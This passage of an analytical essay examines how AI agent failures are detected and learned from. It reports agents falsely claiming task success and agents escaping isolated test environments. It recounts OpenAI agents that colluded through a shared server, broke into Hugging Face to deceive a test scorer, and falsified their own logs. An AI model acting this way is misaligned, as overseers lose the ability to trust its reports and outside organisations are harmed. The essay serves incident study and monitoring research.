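Deliberate misuse makes the lack of a recall more serious. Matias and Zhang cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself between devices, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. Because the models ran on local machines, their developers could not have stopped the worm by switching off a service.

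### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Even when a fault can be corrected, repairs may not keep up with discovery. The best recent figures are for flaws that AI found in ordinary software, not faults in agents. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for security flaws in widely used programs. By 2 November, the models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of them.

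The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in early September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Another 4,866 were listed as reported to the software's maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Most of the remaining entries were duplicates or withdrawn.

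Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the figures differ because Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counts only those with the status "fixed". KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertised its own products at the end of its post. Anthropic's count is the better measure of whether a patch exists, but even by that count only 12 percent of the reported flaws have been patched.

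The backlog of unpatched flaws is growing too. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's page that Openwall (2026) quoted. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to 4,458.

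Not all of those need fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, Poireault writes. Many other reports are recent, and patches take time. Checking is also a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by October. Even when maintainers have released a patch, users may not have installed it.

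Companies that own their software and pay engineers to maintain it seem to be coping better. Anthropic reported that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws in its own products several times faster than before. A retailer correcting its own payment service is more like Oracle than like a small open-source project. But a model's maker that receives thousands of customer reports, many of them mistaken, may be in the same position as the open-source maintainers.

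AI might speed up repairs as well as discoveries, though early results were poor. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers work for 1Password, which sells security software, and newer models have since replaced both they tested. Their results are still a reason not to count a flaw as fixed on the day a patch is installed.

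### When one occurrence is too many

If the retailer immediately noticed every wrong payment and corrected the fault, q would be 1 and T would be 0. The formula would still give one occurrence, because somebody has to be harmed, or nearly harmed, before there is anything to learn from. One mistaken refund is a small harm to accept in order to discover a fault, but some other harms are too serious to allow even once.

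Stein lists deployed agents that have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. These agents had tools that let them take irreversible actions. A company can restore a deleted database if it has a backup, but nobody can make exposed records private again. Many of the new payment tools that AISI counted are for cryptocurrency, where there may be no bank to reverse a mistaken transfer.

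Even a rare fault can cause serious harm when an agent runs often. Suppose an agent in a hospital network publishes a whole database of patient records once in a billion runs. At a million runs a day, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 31 percent. By the rule of three, the developer would need three billion clean test runs to rule out a fault that rare. So the developer probably could not find the fault by testing, and the hospitals could not accept a leak as the way to discover it. They would do better to give the agent a tool that retrieves one patient's record at a time and cannot publish anything.

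Supporters of learning from incidents can reply that near misses often come before a disaster. Suppose that one in 300 occurrences of a fault is a disaster and the rest are near misses, following the highest estimate that Wei and Heim cite. With the refund agent's figures, the fault would occur about 350 times before it was corrected, and the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 70 percent. But if people noticed half of all occurrences and corrected the fault within a day, it would occur only about 12 times, and the chance would fall to 4 percent. Learning from near misses can therefore prevent a disaster that has never happened, provided that people notice them and act quickly, but it cannot help with a fault that does its full damage the first time.

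The formula is also a poor guide when many failures happen at once. Ten wrong payments a day leave the retailer time to react, but if an update made every run go wrong, the agent would make its first 50 wrong payments in about five seconds. If the retailer took half an hour to stop it, the agent would make more than 20,000, at a cost of up to £1 million. Even that would be a faster response than Knight Capital's, whose faulty software traded for 45 minutes. Stein warns that a similar update to a model used by thousands of companies could cause failures across banks or power networks at the same time.

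Some harms might occur without any agent malfunctioning. Stein describes how financial agents acting for many people could cause a bank run by withdrawing money at the same time, or how agents could flood emergency telephone lines with calls. Stein says such dangers are mostly theoretical so far. They would be hard to catch from individual complaints. In a bank run, for example, each agent might have a good reason to withdraw its owner's money, so checking the withdrawals one by one would reveal nothing wrong.

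## How often do agents fail without anyone noticing?

The estimate of 350 wrong payments assumed that the retailer notices 2 percent of them. Nobody seems to have directly measured this probability for agents in real use, but there is a good deal of evidence about silent failures, which raise no alarm and go unnoticed when they happen. A failure can stay silent because the agent reports success, because nobody reads the records that show the failure, or because the person harmed cannot tell that an agent was involved.

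### When the agent reports success

A false success occurs when an agent says it has finished a task but the state of the system shows that it has not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for false successes in the published results of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

In one of them, tau2-bench, agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. Software compares the final state of the company's records with what it should be. Advani collected 9,876 runs by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs, and Advani sorted these failures automatically by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616 the agent claimed to have done the job, in 753 it admitted that it had not or handed the customer over to a person, and 361 were unclear.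 People who labelled 200 of the clear cases by hand agreed with the automatic labels 91.5 percent of the time.

False successes were 36 percent of the failures but only 6 percent of all runs. Counting every unclear case as a false success would raise those shares to 56 and 10 percent. A company needs the share of failures to judge how far it can rely on the agent to report its own failures, and the share of runs to estimate how many customers are wrongly told that the agent succeeded.

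False successes made up between 13 and 79 percent of failures, depending on the model. The rate was highest for a reasoning model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to produce written arguments that the task was complete instead of checking. Across all models, false successes made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 percent in the telephone tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked. This suggests that a second party who can see the result is a good defence, though Advani cautions that one such setting is not enough to establish the cause.

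In the other benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to do personal tasks, such as sending a payment, and then record "success" or "fail" in a database. They recorded success in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a result. This figure leaves out every run that succeeded, so it isn't the share of all runs that were false successes. It also comes from models of the GPT-4o generation, which developers have long since replaced. The share would have been higher if Advani had included two types of agent that recorded success whenever they finished, whatever the outcome.

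#### Why AI judges miss it

Many companies check their agents by having another AI model read the transcript and decide whether the agent did the job. Advani tested five such judges on 295 tau2-bench runs, using five different sets of instructions. A judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification.

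The judges relied too much on the agent's own account. When a transcript contained confident phrases such as "successfully processed", they rated the task as much more likely to be complete, whether or not it was. False successes contain those same phrases. Telling the judges to use a checklist or review the conversation turn by turn did not solve the problem.

Advani reports an even lower score of 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weaker evidence. The judges had to separate false successes from failures the agent had admitted, but were asked whether the agent had completed the task. The correct answer was no in both cases, so a perfect judge would also have scored about 0.5.

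A much simpler program, which counted words and short phrases, scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that were not used to train it. For the same amount of human review, such programs found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. But Advani trained them on runs whose true outcomes were known, which a retailer would have to collect first.

The retailer could check the payment records instead of judging the transcript. This would catch an agent that promised a refund and never paid it. It would catch the refund agent's fault, which was paying the wrong recipient, only if the check also covered who was owed the money.

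#### Making agents check before they claim

In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) asked four models to design simple mechanical parts, such as washers and brackets, by writing code. Software then measured each part against the specification. The models made 156 attempts in a single step and claimed to have finished 98 percent of them. About a third of those claims were false. In more than half of the false claims, the code had not produced a valid part, which an engineer would notice at once. In the other 22, or 14.1 percent of all attempts, the part looked fine but had a flaw, such as a hole in the wrong place.

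The researchers then let the models revise their work, but did not accept a claim of completion until the model had seen measurements of its final design. The measurements did not include a pass or fail result. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156 attempts, or 3.2 percent. When the models received the same measurements but could claim completion without waiting for them, there were 14 silent failures. Most of the improvement over that version therefore came from restricting when an agent may say it has finished, a rule that is easy to copy.

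A better model may not be easier to supervise. In the single-step attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed only 4 times out of 39, but all four failures were silent. DeepSeek V3.2 failed 25 times, and 7 of those failures were silent. On these results, a company that switched from DeepSeek to Claude would get fewer bad parts but no warning about any of them. The counts are small and come from only 13 design tasks, so the true rate of silent failure could be well above or below 14.1 percent. A mechanical engineer who checked the grading also disagreed with some of the verdicts.

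Checking helps only if the agent checks the right thing. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 51 research papers with their code and asked them to set up a new computer so that an experiment from each paper would run. The agents failed in 181 of 255 runs. In 102 of those, the agent had ended the run itself, often after a check that was easier than the real task. For example, an agent might confirm that software loaded without confirming that it could train a model. An agent that stops early is not necessarily claiming success, so the number of false successes may be lower than 102.

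The results look very different depending on what they are a share of:

| Tasks | What was counted | Share of failures | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, all tasks | False successes | 36% | 6% |
| tau2-bench, retail | False successes | 47% | About 10% |
| tau2-bench, telephone | False successes | 3% | 0.4% |
| AppWorld | False successes where the agent recorded a result | 76% | Not available |
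| Mechanical parts, single step | Valid parts wrongly claimed as correct | 39% | 14% |
| Mechanical parts, measured before claiming | Valid parts wrongly claimed as correct | 14% | 3% |
| DeployBench | Runs the agent ended itself | 56% | 40% |

#### From benchmarks to real use

These percentages are not estimates for agents in real use. If 10 percent of the refund agent's runs were false successes, it would mislead 100,000 customers a day, and the retailer would soon find out. Benchmark designers choose tasks hard enough to separate good models from bad ones, while much of a real agent's work is routine. Newer models may also do better than those in the studies.

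More importantly, the benchmarks end when the agent stops, so they measure whether the agent reported a failure but not whether anyone else noticed it later. A customer who has been promised a refund will probably complain when it doesn't arrive. Someone may discover a wrong measurement in a machine part when they try to fit it, or only when the machine breaks. The benchmarks are also far too small to reveal faults as rare as the refund agent's. They do show that an agent's report of success is poor evidence that it succeeded, and that asking another model to read the transcript may add little.

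### When nobody reads the records

Evidence of a failure can sit unnoticed in the operator's own records for months. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began searching its own tests of hacking skills for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organization's systems. The earliest dated from April. The tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the company that built them knew they were connected.

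Anthropic told the three organizations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. It had been able to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, but the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Nobody noticed the gap for several weeks, until staff found the runs in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

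Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, Anthropic reported on 9 September. This is fairly reassuring about severe events of this kind, although the first scan or Claude could have missed some. The reported result does not show how many less serious events there were.

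One of those came to light within three weeks. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was in an automated test in which it made up its own tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the witness form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the instructions prohibited several kinds of action, including submitting anything "destructive", but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

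Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police then found the tip in their own records. Their system had marked it as spam, and no investigator had received it. Both organizations had held a record of the tip for more than two months.

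| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay | When Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three incidents in hacking tests | From April 2026 | 24 July | About three months for the earliest | 30 July |
| A fourth incident in a hacking test | January 2026 | August | Six to eight months | 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 72 days | 9 October |

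*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. But Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before the police heard about it, so the company can fairly be blamed for not looking sooner, but much less for keeping quiet.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with events that had minimal effects on the outside world. That was partly luck, since a spam filter stopped the message rather than anything Anthropic had done. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

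Better monitoring may not catch everything either. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have detected the earlier incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably detected them. Another type, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Advani's judges made much the same mistake by accepting an agent's claim to have finished. Both checks would have worked better if they had relied less on what the agent wrote and more on what it did.

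All of these events happened in tests that Anthropic ran, with complete transcripts and staff who knew how to search them. Most companies that use agents have fewer records and less reason to look. Outsiders know even less. In a letter of 2 September, the American congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered his question about how often models used inside the company had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

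### When nobody can trace the harm to an agent

An operator can find a failure in its records only if they contain some sign of it. Suppose the refund agent sends one customer's home address to another customer, who uses it to harass her. She may go to the police, but she has no reason to suspect a retailer's software, and the retailer's log shows an ordinary email. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that neither the developer nor the company using an AI system may be able to detect widely spread harms. Such harms are discovered only if the people affected report them. The signs may also be divided between several companies, none of which can see the whole pattern.

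Reports from people matter even when a company tries to detect faults automatically. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services, and automatic monitors found the rest. The monitors for the AI services also had a higher false alarm rate, at 11 percent compared with 3.8 percent for the other services.

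One reason was that Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from older kinds of service. These monitors can detect when a service is slow or has stopped responding, but they may miss a model that gives bad answers. Another reason was that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since.

The study was not about agents, and the "people" included Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers. It also covers only incidents that somebody or something detected. To see how much this matters, suppose that people report a certain fraction of the incidents that monitors miss:

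| Share of missed incidents that people report | Share of all incidents that monitors catch | Share of all incidents that nobody records |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | None |
| Half | 45% | 28% |
| One in ten | 14% | 78% |

In each row, people found 38.3 percent of the recorded incidents. This is good evidence that monitors miss a lot, but a company could get the same figure whether it records all of its incidents or less than a quarter of them.

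Microsoft's customers knew which service had failed and where to complain, but people harmed by an agent may not know either. If the police in Philadelphia had read the false tip, they would have seen a message from someone who claimed to recall a person near the scene. They might have concluded that the witness was mistaken or lying and dismissed it.

### Why a rising count may be good news

A simple formula describes how these gaps affect any list of incidents:

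recorded incidents = true incidents × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported once noticed

The refund agent makes 3,650 wrong payments a year. If the retailer notices 2 percent of them, or 73, and clerks report one in ten of those, the incident log will contain about seven. Suppose the retailer then halves the number of wrong payments to 1,825 a year, starts checking payments automatically and encourages its clerks to report mistakes. If it now notices 20 percent of the wrong payments, or 365, and clerks report half of those, the next year's log will contain about 182 incidents. That is about 25 times as many as the year before, although the agent made half as many wrong payments.

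If a company stops looking for incidents, its record can improve while its agents get worse. Somebody who compares two companies by their published incidents may therefore prefer the one that searches less. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in its hacking tests, but the first had happened in January. The run of disclosures shows when Anthropic started looking and is no evidence that its models had suddenly become more dangerous.

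The formula assumes that every incident is equally likely to be noticed, which is too simple. Somebody will report a deleted database within minutes because it stops people from working, but a leaked address may never be connected with the agent. Lists of incidents will therefore overrepresent the visible ones, and an engineer who uses such a list to choose what to fix will concentrate on the wrong faults. Near misses are probably the most poorly recorded, since nobody has been harmed and nobody complains. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely used system for collecting them, unlike older high-risk industries.

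An incident count can still be useful if the share of failures that people notice and report stays the same, or if someone measures how it changes. An audit of AI agents, similar to the American review of patient harm in hospitals, would show how much of a rising count comes from better detection. Without such an audit, it is hard to learn much from the trend, whatever the law requires companies to report.

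### Searching the records afterwards

When nobody notices a failure at the time, it may be easier to find later if an agent made it than if a hospital did, although harm can build up in the meantime. A nurse who gives the wrong dose may leave only a line in a chart, while an agent can leave a complete record of what it read, what it wrote and which tools it used. A computer can search millions of these records, which is far more than a hospital could do with its patients. In August, Anthropic found an incident from January because the transcript still existed.

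Agents also seem not to have destroyed this evidence so far. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and was deceptive in some way, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. This is encouraging, but an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. This gap matters little for innocent mistakes like the refund agent's, because an agent that makes one has no reason to erase the evidence.

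Once the retailer knows what kind of mistake to look for, it could find nearly all of its wrong payments in an afternoon. An engineer would compare the email address on each refund request with the address on the account that received the money, then examine the mismatches. Some would be innocent, because people change their email addresses. If the search found 3,650 wrong payments over the past year and the incident log contained seven, the log would have captured about 0.2 percent of them.

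The search works only if the records still exist and someone has thought of the mistake. Until the first wrong payment comes to light, nobody has a reason to compare email addresses, and each wrong payment looks like a normal refund in the records. Some of the harm is never recorded. The log would show that the agent had sent a customer's address to a stranger, but not what the stranger did with it.

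## What did the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 show about each strategy?

Anthropic began searching its records because of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published that August, sets out events by date, so readers can compare what OpenAI's staff knew at each stage with what they did.

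### The warnings before the break-in

The misuse began in training, two months before the break-in. OpenAI's agents could download software from a shared internal server, one of the few things they could reach outside their own separate environments. On 8 May, an agent received a task that was unintentionally impossible: it had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't access. The agent kept trying, failed to get online through the server, and happened to leave a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

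By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice the agents' collusion for weeks, but OpenAI later wrote that an internal team had seen some of the message board activity and some forbidden internet access around that time.

In late June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking skills. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with attacks so that it could measure their full ability. Most of the agents that caused trouble ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

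| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the server, and an alarm reported scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced the scanning to the test and its message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy traffic made the server unavailable | Staff discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and blocked the routes they knew about |
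| 7 July | | It resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | It asked, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data |
| 19 July | An alarm reported unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
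| 20–21 July | | It connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face, and then told the public |

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Less than 13 hours after an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's systems, the agents had administrative control over several groups of its machines. They also copied private source code and some private data.

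OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role until about a week after the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The discovery was partly luck, because the alarm on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and staff found the link to Hugging Face while investigating that. Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might have worked out the connection anyway, but probably later.

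### A gate at release would have come too late

A review before release could not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so the model would never have reached such a review. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, two days before the break-in, so whoever approved the launch could not have taken the attack into account.

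The harm came from a hacking test, which is itself part of design-time assurance. Developers run these tests to find out what safeguards a model will need, and measuring a dangerous ability accurately requires removing some of the usual safeguards. Once OpenAI had turned off its filters, preventing harm depended almost entirely on the isolation of the test environment. A safety case for the test would have needed evidence for a claim such as "no agent in this test can reach the internet". The events of 26 May had already shown that a similar claim was false.

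In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident entirely. She thinks talk of rogue machines distracts from OpenAI's responsibility. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

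A good deal of evidence supports Khlaaf's position. OpenAI gave many of its training and testing jobs the same login to the server, and Wijk and colleagues understood that the server's makers had not specifically designed it to keep users' activity separate. An engineer could have applied STPA to the server before the tests began. Someone told to look for ways isolation could fail would not find it hard to think of one agent passing a message to another.

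The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws, which supports the researchers in Axios. When staff closed one route, the agents found another in less than two days. But an engineer can disconnect a server without knowing its flaws. OpenAI repaired the server on 5 and 6 July and kept using it, then removed it completely from the research environment after the attack. This removed the hazard instead of guarding against it, but two weeks late. "Entirely" is still too strong, because agents that need to install software need a source for it, and any replacement may have its own flaws.

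OpenAI could also have treated impossible tasks as a hazard and removed much of the agents' reason to misbehave, by leaving out the most doubtful tasks or limiting the time agents spent on them. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to break into by the intended method. Either step would have had a drawback, because a task that defeats every current model may be the one that reveals what the next model can do.

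It is much less likely that anyone would have predicted the scale of the cooperation. Before May, a reviewer who warned that hundreds of agents would organize themselves through a software server might have struggled to be taken seriously. By July, agents had been leaving each other messages for two months, so nobody needed to predict such cooperation.

### Why the near misses did not stop the tests

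OpenAI therefore had what incident-driven learning needs most, a series of near misses involving the same kind of system. The break-in started 46 days after a team saw part of the problem on 26 May, and 14 days after the alarm on 27 June. The warning failed to pass between people at the same company, whereas before the crash of TWA Flight 514 a warning had failed to pass from one airline to another.

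The right decision on 27 June is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. An on-call responder who sees scanning during a hacking test may reasonably conclude that the agents are doing what the testers asked. It was unusual, though, that the agents were communicating with each other and using the server as a way into the network. The responders had identified both, but OpenAI writes that even in early July the message board's existence and the significance of the communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

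The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend. By then staff knew that agents had taken administrator control of the server, and they had spent only two days on the response. They treated the takeover mainly as a security problem. They removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable routes, and told the server's maker about the flaw. These steps were sensible, but they addressed the server's weaknesses without changing the agents.

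Those agents had learned bad habits. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that agents had sometimes received rewards after exploiting their surroundings. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to access it, copied it and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and serious unauthorized communication between agents also rose sharply. The model that attacked Hugging Face had been in training while the first message board was active, and rebuilding the server would not remove what the model had learned.

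The correction after the attack was more thorough but not immediately complete. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which shows that a developer has to find every copy of a model even when it keeps the model on its own computers.

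#### OpenAI's claims about its safeguards

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have caught the attack. It says its filters would have flagged the agents' work on the hacking test as unsafe, and that a model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the software and standing instructions from Codex cut their tendency to attack systems outside the task by more than 99 percent.

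These results are encouraging for Codex users, but they do not show that the tests were safe, because OpenAI deliberately ran them without these protections. Even a 100-fold reduction, if it had applied equally across the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, would have left about seven taking part, and the agents could share whatever any one of them discovered.

The other claim concerns a monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI has since extended it to its research, and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents were not subtle. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the others. But a commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, quotes OpenAI as having improved the monitor specifically on the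 types of behaviour seen in the incident. The monitor may therefore recognize this attack but miss a different one.

An alarm did reach OpenAI's staff two weeks before the break-in, so the new rule about how they respond to alerts may be a more important change. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, somebody would have had to show that the alert was false to keep it going, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as a safety case does. The rule will disrupt a lot of work if there are many false alarms, and OpenAI has not yet published how often staff follow it.

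### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI investigated its own failure but also let outsiders look at part of the evidence. It invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August, for six days in all. They took no payment, although OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

The extra visits let the investigators see more transcripts and correct a mistake. At first, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. They estimate that the full collection covers a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. They had also assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in some project. They learned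 only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

The most useful finding by Wijk and colleagues is that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. They report that the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours of starting the message board, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. This contradicts part of OpenAI's account, which describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. A developer that accepted OpenAI's explanation might respond by hiding the solutions more carefully, which would have done little to stop these agents.

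The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained at least one false entry. The investigators found only small, obvious tests and saw no sign that an agent had hidden anything important. These tests still matter because an investigation depends on its records.

#### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they cooperated. They did not cover why training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its response and planned corrections were adequate.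 The investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away.

OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They declare at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, but the declaration gives the investigators a way to signal that something is missing.

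The investigators also had too much material to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, and three people could not read more than 1,000 of them in six days. They handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers ran on. These assistants made mistakes, and one missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summarized a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively. When the investigators asked another to check the summary, it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh.

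Wijk and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and say they cannot rule out that their assistants lied. The broad findings are probably reliable, since they rest on thousands of consistent messages. The finer estimates, such as how many agents had a particular motive, are less reliable.

#### The argument about independence

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about the investigation's value. Several thought the team was too small and its questions too narrow. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That commenter wanted an investigator with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board. Another said the researchers should have withdrawn publicly once they realized the agents' cooperation had begun outside the period they were allowed to study.

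The investigators had already answered part of this criticism in their report. They admit that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also point out that OpenAI answered their questions readily and supplied more data when asked. In the forum discussion, one of them replied that root causes had been outside the agreed scope. Another reader welcomed the report, despite its limits, as much better than an account from OpenAI alone.

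The critics are right that the investigation lacked independence. In American aviation, the company under investigation may contribute its expertise, but it does not choose the questions or edit the report. The critics' case is weaker if they mean the OpenAI investigation was a whitewash, since it corrected the company's account of the agents' motive and revealed how many of them took part. Its main flaw was leaving OpenAI to answer the questions that matter most for prevention. Outsiders have checked what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June or whether the new controls are good enough.

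For a fuller investigation, METR says investigators should be able to search the training data to find out how often similar behaviour occurred during training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally they would also run experiments that leave out parts of the data, to see which parts caused the behaviour. OpenAI did search its own training records and reported an unflattering finding, that bad behaviour had increased, but nobody outside the company can tell what else the search found. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report also leaves out the exact instructions the agents received, which another company would want to see before running a similar test.

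### Did the lessons spread?

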